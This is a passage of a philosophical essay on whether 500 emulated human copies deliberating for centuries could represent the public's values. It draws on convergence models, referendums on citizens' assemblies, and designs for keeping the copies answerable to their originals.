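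Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It is attractive partly because the researchers do not have to choose between Brandt, Railton and Carlsmith first, since the simulated person could spend a thousand years on that question before writing anything. But the researchers would still have to choose the person and the environment, and Carlsmith's worry applies to both choices. The person would also begin alone, with the risk of madness that worried Wei Dai.

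If the researchers chose Elias, the simulated Elias might leave his tradition after 200 years, as the copy did, and then continue deliberating for another 10,000. The real Elias would have no part after the first step. The AI would not have to persuade him, because its goal would depend on what the simulation would write, not on whether he agreed.

But losing its faith would not determine what function the simulated Elias wrote. It might write one that favoured a world without religion, or one that favoured a world in which people like the real Elias could keep their traditions and decide for themselves when to leave them. Its conclusions about God would affect the real Elias much less than its conclusions about how to treat people who still believed.

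## When the loss of representativeness matters

Marta's copy opposes settling other star systems and Elias's copy has left his religion, both for reasons their originals may never understand. How much this should trouble the public depends partly on whether other people's copies would have reached the same conclusions. If any 500 people's copies would have, it hardly matters which 500 people the organisers drew. It also depends on why the public should listen to the verdict. People might trust it because it is probably right or because it is their own, and three centuries of change weaken the second reason more.

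### Three ways reflection could go

Suppose we could place a person's values on a line, and that a year of reflection changes them like this:

next year's position = c + λ × (this year's position − c) + accident.

Here c is the position that the best arguments support, and λ is the share of a person's distance from c that remains after a year of thought. The accident is anything else that moves the person that year, such as a charismatic friend. Real values are far more complicated, but the model separates three possibilities.

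If λ is 0.98 and accidents are negligible, two people who start 40 points apart are about a tenth of a point apart after 300 years. In that case, the choice of sample affects only how long reflection takes to converge and how likely the group is to go wrong before it does.

If λ is 1, c cancels out of the equation, so the best arguments don't bring people closer together. Without accidents, the two people are still 40 points apart after 300 years. Conclusions then depend on starting values, so the choice of sample determines the outcome.

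Suppose λ is 1 and accidents typically move each person by one point a year, in a random direction. After 300 years, each person will typically be about 17 points from where they started, and two people who began in the same place may be far apart. In this case, we cannot learn what humanity would conclude even from a perfect sample, because humanity might conclude any of several things.

### Reasons to expect convergence, and doubts

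In the interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, arrive at that view and want to act on it. They conclude that this is unlikely.

People already agree about a great deal, which is one reason for hope. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them may still want different things in the end. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want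 would both start by curing diseases. With enough technology, the first might then create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in those lives.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their views moved closer to everyone else's, but reflection was not the main cause.

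Another reason for hope is that attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries. Forethought gives this limited weight, because people with modern values will naturally approve of the trend that led to them. If Germany had won the Second World War, attitudes might have changed in a different direction, and people might now approve of that change instead. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot protest, and a random sample of living adults includes neither group.

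More thinking would remove factual mistakes and errors of logic that people recognise once someone points them out. Whether it would remove the remaining disagreements depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants. If there are, careful thinkers from different backgrounds might all discover them, though they might still find the truth too strange to act on, or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, ending the disagreements would require people to agree in enormous detail without a common reason to do so. Even two people who conclude that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

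MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, compare three scenarios. In the first, reflection leads almost no two people to the same conclusions. In the second, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a large share of thinkers of every kind converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second scenario less likely than the other two, though many people believe it. They think shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details, and that anything powerful enough to settle them, such as a compelling argument, would probably persuade other kinds of thinkers too.

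This is a problem for the emulation project. If humans converged only with each other, the thinkers would have to be human, but it would hardly matter which humans were chosen, so 500 random copies would work very well. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, either almost any competent thinkers would do or the makeup of the sample is crucial.

### If starting values decide

Stocker expects reflection to leave fundamental disagreements in place. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some values are good in themselves but incompatible. No society could have all the virtues of both Athens, which offered its citizens broad political participation, and Sparta, which offered discipline and military service. Classical and Christian ideals have coexisted for two thousand years, yet nobody has built a state on the classical model without systematically breaking Christian rules. If Berlin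 was right, reasonable people could reflect indefinitely and still prefer different societies.

If a group that lives together for centuries adopts whichever outlook had more supporters at the start, its initial makeup would matter more than the makeup of an opinion poll's sample. A poll with 2 points too many supporters of an outlook is off by only 2 points. But suppose 52 percent of the world's adults lean towards one outlook and 48 percent towards its rival. A random sample of 500 has nearly one chance in five of starting with the wrong majority, and the group would then adopt the outlook that fewer adults favor.

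Some people might also be immune to reflection. Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as values that could survive it. A fanatic may regard giving up the creed as the greatest possible evil, and so never seriously consider it. A random sample would include roughly the same proportion of fanatics as the public, which is fair, but they could gain disproportionate influence. In the random-copying model described earlier, if one person in a group of 500 never changes their view, an average of about 45 percent of the group will hold that view because of them after 300 rounds. Real people would resist a bad creed better than the model's members do, but anyone who refuses to change their mind has an advantage over people who are willing to.

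MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise than in convergence. Most people might be content with a comfortable, familiar utopia, for which the Milky Way would be more than enough. A minority might want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, and could take the other galaxies, so each side would get nearly everything it wanted. They think such bargains could work even if very few people, perhaps as few as one in a million, reach the correct view and want to act on it.

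A sample of 500 represents small minorities poorly. It has a 61 percent chance of missing a minority of one in a thousand, and only about one chance in 2,000 of including anyone from a minority of one in a million. If the copies decided by majority vote, they might also ban something that the majority cared little about but a minority valued above everything else. Compromise is difficult when two groups want the same resources for worshipping different gods, because they have little to trade. It also allows extortion, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care give something up.

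### If accidents decide

Forethought points out that two people who set out from the same spot must still be close together after walking 10 metres, but that even a slight difference in direction will have separated them after 100 miles. If their paths differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people today may agree as much as they do only because they have done so little moral reflection. With more reflection, they could diverge because their values differ, or because of something as trivial as which book they read first.

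Philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what it shows, and Dai doubts that more arguments alone would fix this. Each argument can have several replies, and each reply can have several more, so the number grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, there are about 3.5 billion at the twentieth level. If the 500 copies divided these among themselves, each would have to read 64 a day for 300 years to cover them all. In practice they would read a small fraction of the arguments, and their intuitions and luck would determine which ones.

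Dai also thinks morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt moral views partly to win others' respect. People rarely discuss this openly, because admitting that they hold a view for status lowers their status. He suspects that this makes the problem hard to fix, even with better philosophy and technology. He doesn't measure how much of moral opinion status explains, but his view fits the experiments in which the popularity of a song or a political view depended on early choices.

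What earns status varies from group to group. Suppose a much-admired copy makes severe self-denial fashionable in year 20. By year 60, the copies who rose by praising self-denial are choosing what the group discusses, and by year 200 hardly anyone remembers that it began as a fashion. In another run, the same person might have lost an argument in year 19 and never started the fashion. A group might instead award status for finding mistakes, which would give members a reason to reason well, but whether that custom took hold could also be an accident.

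The repeated runs described earlier would show how much accidents affect the outcome, but they might not show how much starting values do. Different random samples of 500 start with nearly the same mix of values, so they might all agree even if starting values decided everything. The organisers would also need runs whose members were chosen to differ, such as one of devout believers and another of atheists. If those runs agreed, starting values would matter little for the question they discussed. A Forethought podcast on AI systems discusses a similar test of whether different epistemic constitutions, or rules for forming beliefs, converge.

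### What gives the verdict its authority

On an epistemic view of authority, people should listen to the copies because the copies are likely to be right. The copies are then meant to change their minds. Their resemblance to the public is useful only at the start, because people with different lives notice different things, and the organisers might improve on a random sample by adding people from small groups that it would probably miss. On a democratic view, a decision has authority over people only if they can accept it as their own. Adding extra members of small groups would give those groups more than an equal say. Lafont also argues that a correct answer still lacks authority if the public has not accepted it. The filter claim, that deliberation improves opinion, therefore matters most on the epistemic view, while the mirror claim matters most on the democratic one.

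Forethought makes a related distinction between procedures that give people what they want and procedures that pool their best guesses about what is right. Suppose the copies vote 275 to 225. If they were voting for what they wanted, 225 of them didn't get it, but if they were guessing at what is right, the 225 were probably mistaken and should welcome the result. If each copy independently had a 55 percent chance of being right, the odds that the majority was right would be about 23,000 to 1. But centuries of conversation would have made their votes far from independent, so the real odds would be much lower.

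The table combines the two views of authority with the three ways reflection could go.

| | Authority from good judgment | Authority from public acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection converges | The loss hardly matters | The loss matters until the public has caught up |
| Starting values decide | The verdict shows what follows from particular values | The makeup of the sample is crucial |
| Accidents decide | The verdict is weak evidence, but its arguments may be good | Even a perfect sample gives the verdict no claim on the public |

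If reflection converges and we want good judgment, it matters little that the copies no longer think like the public. The public would agree with them if it did the same work, just as it would agree with mathematicians if it worked through their proof. The copies could still all share a mistake. A varied sample reduces that risk, and a panel of unusually good thinkers might too.

On the democratic view, convergence makes the gap between the copies and the public temporary in principle, but the public would have to close it itself. Forethought doubts that many people would defer to a more reflective version of themselves. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would favour spending the money on strangers. Explaining the arguments might not help either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of trying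 to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

When the copies' starting values determine the verdict, someone who wants good judgment has to ask whether some starting values are better than others. If there are moral facts, the copies whose values led them to the truth are worth following, but we can't identify those copies from the vote. If there are no moral facts, the copies can still work out what each set of values implies. The most useful report would then break down the verdict by starting values, with findings such as "those who started out believing that nature is sacred mostly opposed settlement". Marta could look for the copies who had started out most like her.

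On the democratic view, a random sample is most valuable here, and losing its balance does the most harm. The copies' opinions could change a great deal without injustice if each starting outlook kept its fair share of influence. If a slim majority converted everyone else to its views, people who shared the minority's values would lose their representatives, even though the organisers drew the sample fairly.

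If accidents determine which conclusion the copies reach, their reaching it is weak evidence that it is right. Their arguments may still be worth reading, because a proof found by luck is still valid.

On the democratic view, such a verdict has no force. The copies' conclusion is one of many that humanity might have reached, so nobody can say that the public would have chosen it. People sometimes settle a question by lot and may be right to accept the result, but only if they agreed to the method beforehand. They could also do this by tossing a coin, without running emulations for 300 years.

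### Who decides before the reflection begins

Stocker objects that people would have to make many of the biggest decisions before a long reflection could start. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to have either is the kind of question the reflection is meant to answer. A fair sample of 500 would not make these earlier decisions fair, and emulation adds more of them. Somebody must decide that copying people is acceptable, design the virtual world and choose the questions.

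He also doubts that the thinkers would judge their own society impartially. He asks whether its philosophers would admit that conscious AI systems had mattered if people had created and destroyed trillions of them to make the reflection possible. The 500 copies would also have a conflict of interest, for example in deciding what share of the world's resources emulations should receive. Random selection could not prevent this, because becoming emulations gave all of them an interest that their originals lack.

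A pause of 10,000 years would also require some 500 generations to give up benefits for distant descendants. Stocker quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat living people as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking the pause. Running the reflection in 110 days removes much of this objection for the originals. The copies bear the burden instead, and people who had lived for only a few decades would have committed them to three centuries of work.

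In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson (2021) objects more broadly to proposals for pauses lasting from centuries to a million years. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices, made by people who influence each other, add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government much stronger than one that only prevented nuclear war. People living under it would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the pause might never end.

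Hanson's argument implies that including all 10 billion people would not preserve representativeness either, because the pause itself would lead them to value pauses. Fast emulation reduces this effect outside the computer, but the copies inside would still come to value the pause. If they needed a two-thirds majority to finish, 167 of them could keep the reflection going. An end date fixed in advance would prevent that, but the organisers would then be deciding when the thinking was complete.

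Defenders of reflection reply that the alternative also leaves the decision to a few. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that without a plan, private actors competing for resources would shape the universe by accident, and whoever moved first would decide for everyone else. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, which came to define its age although most people took no part in it. Nobody asked those people whether they wanted its results, whereas a random sample at least gives every adult an equal chance of selection. Defenders can also narrow the pause to forbid only changes that are impossible to undo, not those that are merely hard to undo. That makes the plan less oppressive, but almost any change short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort, so someone would still have to decide how much effort is too much.

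These replies show that some small group will probably have great influence whatever happens, but not that it should be this one. They are more convincing as reasons to consult the copies than to obey them.

### Advice and irreversible choices

If the public uses the verdict as advice, the loss of representativeness does limited harm in every cell of the table. People can test the arguments, ignore those that fail, and change course later if they were wrong to accept one. The copies only have to give advice worth hearing, which they can do without resembling anyone.

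An irreversible choice removes the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose such a step has probability q of being a mistake, the mistake would cost L, and waiting long enough to find out would cost C. Waiting is then better whenever

qL > C.

If there is a 10 percent chance that settling other star systems would ruin the whole future, waiting is worthwhile unless it would lose more than a tenth of the future's value. MacAskill's 10,000 years is only a thousandth of one percent of a billion years. Hanson's objection can be understood as a claim that waiting would lose much more than this suggests, because it would change society irreversibly. The comparison also assumes that people would discover the mistake by waiting, which is doubtful if accidents determine what they conclude.

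A reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* adds that humanity might die out while it waits. The reader also warns against long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against experience. If each step had a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 300 steps would have about a 5 percent chance of being free of errors. The reader would therefore let reflection and expansion go on together. Experience would catch some mistakes that argument misses, but the first settlers might permanently close off the most important choices before the reflection finished.

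The importance of representativeness also depends on which way the copies vote. They voted against settlement, and if the public follows them by leaving other star systems alone, a later generation could reverse that. If 70 percent had voted to start settling at once, following them might commit every later generation. The public could reasonably act on the vote against settlement for a while with little evidence that the copies still represented it, but demand much more evidence before acting on a vote to settle.

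Advice can become a decision without anyone intending it. Dai expects that when AI systems produce more philosophy than people have time to read, many will be tempted to let the systems draw the final conclusions. The copies' 150,000 person-years of argument would create the same temptation. A government facing an urgent choice might read the summary, see a large majority and act on it, even if the organisers had clearly labelled the results advisory.

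## Ways to keep the copies answerable to their originals

To keep a government from acting on an unchecked summary, organisers could give the originals some control over the copies. They could let the originals vote on the verdict, restart the copies before they change much, or make the copies report as they deliberate. They could also store the scans and consult them only when a particular question comes up.

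### A vote on the verdict

The simplest design keeps the 300 years of deliberation and adds a referendum. On day 110 the organisers publish the copies' verdict against settling other star systems. People discuss it for a few months, and the verdict takes effect only if voters approve it. The whole public would have to take part, because a vote by the 500 originals alone would be little more than an opinion poll.

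Several governments have held referendums on proposals from citizens' assemblies. In 2004 British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform recommended the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The ballot question, printed in the assembly's *Final Report*, asked voters about this proposal. In May 2005, 57.69 percent voted yes, and yes won in 77 of the 79 districts, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). But the law required 60 percent of all votes as well as a majority in 48 districts, so the proposal failed. Support fell to 39.1 percent when the province voted on the single transferable vote again in 2009, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005 2009 2018 electoral referenda*.

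Ontario held a similar vote in October 2007. The 103 randomly chosen members of its assembly spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, then consulted the public and debated the options. They chose a system that gives each voter one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, with extra seats to roughly match each party's total to its share of the party vote. Stephenson and Tanguay (2009), in *Ontario’s Referendum on Proportional Representation*, report that the members preferred it to the existing system by 86 to 16. They then voted 94 to 8 to recommend it, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *38th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2007). In the referendum, 36.9 percent of voters supported the new system, and it won a majority in 5 of 107 districts. The Government of Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* (2007) required 60 percent overall and a majority in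 at least 64 districts for adoption.

Many voters may not have known much about the plan. British Columbia's government posted its assembly's report to every household, but Ontarians had to ask for a copy of theirs. Stephenson and Tanguay surveyed 1,000 Ontarians just after the vote and found that people who felt familiar with the proposed system were more likely to have supported it. Their model predicts 25.4 percent support if nobody had heard of the system and 43.9 percent if everyone had felt very familiar with it. Since 84 percent of the assembly had supported it, familiarity would have closed only a small part of the gap between voters and the assembly. But feeling familiar with a plan is different from studying it for months, so the survey can't show what Ontarians would have decided in the assembly's place.

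Irish voters decide constitutional amendments by simple majority, and they have both accepted and rejected proposals that began in a citizens' assembly. In 2018, 66.4 percent voted to replace a near-total constitutional ban on abortion with a clause allowing parliament to legislate on it, as an assembly had recommended. In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality.

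The first amendment would have extended the constitution's definition of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships" (GCN). The assembly had also wanted to protect families not based on marriage, according to the Green European Journal's *Family and Care*. The second amendment would have replaced passages about a woman's "duties in the home" with a clause about family care. The No vote was 67.69 percent on the family amendment and 73.93 percent on the care amendment, the latter being the highest No vote in any Irish referendum (RTÉ, 2024). The care amendment lost in all 39 constituencies, on a turnout of 44.3 percent (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*).

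However, the care amendment differed from the assembly's proposal. The assembly wanted to require the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. A parliamentary committee kept that duty but changed "wider community", which it thought had no established legal meaning, to care outside the home and family (Oireachtas (2024)). The government then limited the clause to care that family members give one another, and proposed only that the state "shall strive to support" it, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens’ Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment* (2024).

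Official minutes quoted in The Irish Times' *Official records show costs row over care referendum wording* (2024) record concern that a stronger duty would increase the state's legal risk and draw judges into decisions about resources. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes great disappointment at the narrower clause, because the assembly had hoped to give carers rights that courts could enforce. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that David Farrell, an expert on deliberative democracy, said the defeats called into question the government's "dismissive treatment" of the assembly. Because voters were offered the narrower clause, we cannot tell whether they would have rejected the assembly's own wording.

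Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, points out that when mini-publics only advise, policymakers can choose the recommendations that suit them and ignore the rest. The copies would face the same risk. A government could turn "never settle other star systems" into "strive to avoid settling them" and then hold a referendum on the weaker wording. The copies could write the question themselves, but somebody else would have to check that it was fair.

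The required majority matters as much as the wording. British Columbia's proposal would have passed in 2005 under the Irish rule. A 60 percent threshold protects people from a change that barely half of them want, but it also lets a minority keep the existing system. The date matters too, because public support can change quickly. In British Columbia it fell by almost 19 points in four years, even though the government provided more information and funded campaigns on both sides the second time. A referendum on the copies' verdict would likewise show what the public accepted in the month of the vote.

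Under a referendum, the copies' verdict takes effect only if enough of the public accepts it, which supplies the actual acceptance that Lafont requires. The referendum does not restore the copies' input representativeness, because their opinions remain as far from the public's as before. It also does not test their output representativeness, because voters have not gone through the same deliberation. The design fails when the copies are right for reasons that voters cannot follow within the campaign.

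### Accepting a verdict one dislikes

In a referendum, people's opinions of a proposal are mixed up with their opinions of whoever made it. Survey experiments can separate the two by describing the same decision to everyone but varying who made it. Spada and Peixoto cite experimental work by Germann (2024), which found that citizens saw a mini-public as significantly less legitimate when it was even slightly less representative. If people regarded 300 years of change as a loss of representativeness, they would probably trust the copies less, however fairly the organisers had drawn the sample.

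That finding does not show whether people accept a mini-public's verdict when they disagree with it. The survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien comes closer, because it separated trust in an assembly's members from liking its decision. But those members had deliberated as ordinary citizens and then gone home. A direct test for the emulation case would tell people who favour settlement that a group had voted against it. A random half would hear that the group had deliberated for a weekend, and the other half that it had deliberated for 300 years. The difference in acceptance would show whether longer deliberation raised or lowered people's trust.

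### Sixty short runs

In the second design, the organisers run the 500 copies for five subjective years and have them write notes. Then they start again from the original scans and give the notes to the new copies. Sixty runs add up to 300 subjective years, but no copy lives through more than five of them. Each run takes less than two days in the outside world.

This design limits how much any one person changes. At the rate of loss assumed for Marta's copy, a copy would still have about 83 percent of its connections to its original after five years, compared with almost none after 300. The design also restores input representativeness at the start of every run, because the new copies think as their originals did when the engineers scanned them. But the final verdict estimates what the public would conclude after five years with a library written by earlier copies, and the public might reach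 a different conclusion after 300 continuous years.

Values can still drift through the notes. Suppose we can place the copies' views on a line, and that they begin each run at their originals' position. During the run, the notes pull them part of the way towards the previous group's conclusion, and their own discussions push them another d points in the same direction. If D(n) is the distance between the originals' position and the conclusion of run n, then

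D(n) = w × D(n − 1) + d,

where D(0) is 0 and w is the weight the copies give to the notes.

| Weight given to the notes (w) | Distance after 60 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | d |
| 0.5 | 2d |
| 0.9 | about 10d |
| 1 | 60d |

Restarted copies that accept all the notes from earlier runs will drift as far as if nobody had restarted them, but ignoring the notes wastes the earlier work. It would be best for the new copies to give a lot of weight to arguments they can check and very little to bare conclusions. For example, a proof that two moral principles contradict each other can safely be passed from run to run, but a claim like "we came to see that family ties do not matter" should not be.

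The notes would also lose information. By the last run, earlier groups would have put in 147,500 person-years, and in five years nobody could read more than a tiny part of what they had written, so each group would have to summarise the work so far. If every summary kept 95 percent of the important points in the one before it, only about 5 percent of the first group's points would survive 59 handovers. Whoever wrote the summaries would have great influence over what later copies thought about.

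Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years, suggests ways to detect drift that would also work here. One sign is that an informed mind's wishes plainly contradict values the original clearly stated. Another is that a less-informed version, after hearing a faithful summary, is confident that the informed one has broken a rule it never wanted broken. A third is that the verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order of the arguments. To check for these signs, the organisers could ask new copies to question the previous group before it stops, and give half of the new copies the notes in a different order.

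These checks could also block real progress. A new copy of Elias might be sure that a successor who had given up prayer had broken a rule, even if the successor had good reasons. Some reasons might take more than five years to understand. Elias's first copy left his tradition after 200 years of study, and a series of five-year copies might never get that far, however good their notes.

Restarting people is also morally troubling. The sixty runs would create 30,000 copies, each of whom would spend five years making friends and plans before being stopped. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Organisers could suspend the copies instead of deleting them, or let them retire to a virtual world with no part in the deliberation, but they would then need computers to store or run all 30,000. Copies who expected to be shut down might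 also use their notes to campaign for longer runs.

### Reports along the way

The third design keeps the same copies for all 300 years but makes them report at regular intervals. The originals read each report, ask questions and decide whether the run should continue. A conclusion that would seem absurd on day 110 might be easier to accept if the originals had followed the reasoning in stages.

Speed is the main difficulty. If the copies run at 1,000 times human speed while the originals take a week to comment, about 19 subjective years pass before the copies receive the comments. By then they may have abandoned the argument the originals are commenting on. The organisers could suspend the copies during each pause, so that they noticed no gap. With a report every 25 subjective years and a week's pause after each, there would be 12 reports and the whole process would take about 194 days instead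 of 110. Slowing the copies down would also help. At ten times human speed, a week's wait would last only 70 days for them, but the run would take 30 years and many of the originals would die before it finished.

The reports could restore some agreement between the copies and the people who read them, because both would change. But if only the 500 originals read them, the originals would become another mini-public. They would know things the rest of the public did not, and their approval would raise the same problem of representation as the copies' verdict. Everyone else would also need the reports and time to discuss them, so the design works best as a series of small Deliberation Days.

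Even a week would be little time to review each report. Twenty-five years of work by 500 copies is 12,500 person-years, and most people would read a few pages about it. They might also approve a series of small changes without noticing the total change. Suppose each report moves the copies' position by two points on a 100-point scale, and readers object only to moves of five points or more. After 12 reports the position has moved 24 points, and nobody has objected. Each report should therefore compare the copies' current views with their views on the first day, as well as with those in the previous report.

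The power to stop the run can also bias the sample. Suppose 300 copies oppose settlement and 200 support it at year 100. If originals may withdraw their own copies, and 100 who favour settlement withdraw copies that oppose it, the remaining copies split 200 to 200. The majority has disappeared without any copy changing its mind, and the remaining group is no longer a random sample.

A collective decision to stop would avoid this, but the originals could still wait for a report they liked. If the copies' majority were equally likely to fall on either side in each of the 12 reports, independently of the others, the originals would get at least one report they liked in 4,095 cases out of 4,096. Real reports would resemble each other more than that, so the chance would be lower. The organisers could prevent such selection by deciding in advance which reasons justify stopping, such as evidence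 of cruelty or of some copies controlling the others, and by excluding a majority's dislike of the latest conclusion.

### Scans kept for later

In the fourth design, the engineers store the scans until the public faces a particular choice. They then start the copies, explain the situation, ask for a judgment and stop them again. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective month of briefing and discussion takes about 43 minutes.

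*AGI and Lock-in* compares stored minds with writing. The people who wrote the Bible still influence people today, but nobody can find out what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined, because the text does not record enough of their thinking. A stored emulation could answer new questions in as much detail as anyone wanted.

Computers can also store information far more reliably than people can remember it. If a computer keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. More copies reduce the error further, and keeping them in different places prevents a local disaster from destroying them all. But these measures protect only the stored scan. Once the emulation is running, what it learns can change its values, even if the computer makes no mistakes.

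This design preserves input representativeness better than the others, but only for the public as it was when engineers made the scans. If researchers had scanned a random sample of American adults in 1972, more than 40 percent of those scans would support a law against interracial marriage when first woken, even if that happened today. The sample would represent today's Americans very badly. For the first few years after a scan, the public could ask the living originals instead. Scans would have an advantage when the public needed many quick judgments. They would also have one after the originals had died or changed, but by then the public would have changed too.

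The briefing would matter more as the scans aged. A copy of Marta woken after 200 years would have to learn about new countries, technologies and dangers before it could say anything useful about settling other star systems. Whoever chose what to tell it could affect its answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several copies of the same mind, briefing them differently and having them discuss the result. The copies could also advise on how to brief each other. If they still disagreed, the public would know that Marta's scanned values did not settle the question.

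An institution that feared drift could refuse to let the copies consider whatever had caused the disagreement. It could even ban philosophical inquiry, and so preserve values that would prove incoherent if examined. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this as possible but does not recommend it. The long reflection is supposed to correct humanity's moral mistakes, and copies that weren't allowed to learn would preserve them.

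Stored scans might be most useful as a check on the copies that had deliberated for 300 years. The organisers could run a new set of copies from the scans, spend a subjective month explaining the long-running copies' case to them, and ask whether they found it convincing. If 70 percent did, the public would have some evidence that people who share its values could accept the conclusion without centuries of change. But the new copies would still not be the public, and the long-running copies might be very good at persuading them.

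### Persuasion without understanding

All four designs depend on someone judging what other minds have concluded, and critics worry that this judge would be easy to manipulate. Marta's copy remembers her fears and knows which arguments used to move her. After three centuries of debate practice, it might be able to persuade her of almost anything. Her agreement would then show how persuasive the copy was, and she might understand the question no better.

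Access to her scan would make the problem worse. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers could investigate a person's motives by holding thousands of conversations with digital copies of that person, in both stressful and relaxing settings. A persuader could use the same method to find the wording most likely to convince Marta, then present it to her as if for the first time. The organisers would need to keep the long-running copies away from the scans.

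Dissenting copies would offer some protection. In the settlement example, 150 of the 500 disagree with the verdict, and they have had as much practice in debate as the majority. Giving both sides equal space would make it harder for either to win by skill alone. But after centuries together, the two sides might share assumptions that the originals reject, and then neither would argue for what most originals believe. Newly woken scans could argue for it, though they would have had much less practice in debate.

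The organisers could also test whether voters had understood the argument by asking them to explain the copies' main reason and the strongest objection to it, then comparing the votes of those who could with the votes of those who could not. They could hold a second vote some months later, since most of the changes in Dallas faded once people went home. An opinion that vanished within weeks would be a poor basis for a permanent decision, though a lasting one would not prove that people had understood the argument, because opinions formed by propaganda can last too.

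The opposite objection is that a veto for the originals defeats the purpose of deliberating, because a referendum would give unconsidered opinions the final say over 150,000 person-years of thought. The Ontario survey gives this worry some support. People who knew little about the proposed system were more likely to vote against it, and Stephenson and Tanguay suggest that some of them may have chosen the existing system because they knew what to expect from it. A veto held by poorly informed people therefore tends to protect whatever already exists, even a widespread practice that the copies had concluded was as bad as slavery.

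One way to discourage voters from using the veto without thinking is to have a new random sample of living people spend a weekend questioning the copies' arguments before the referendum, then publish their findings. These people would have changed much less than the copies, so the public could more easily judge how far to trust them. Voters inclined to reject the verdict would have a reason to reconsider if the sample accepted it, and nobody could dismiss the public's rejection as mere ignorance if the sample rejected it too.

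Another option is to let the originals delay a conclusion instead of vetoing it permanently. They could send it back for a year, and the copies would have to explain it better or change it. This works well for decisions that people can later reverse. For an irreversible step such as launching settlers, the copies could still impose their view once the delay expired, so the public would need the right to refuse indefinitely. But a majority that kept refusing could then prevent settlement for centuries without ever having considered the arguments for it.
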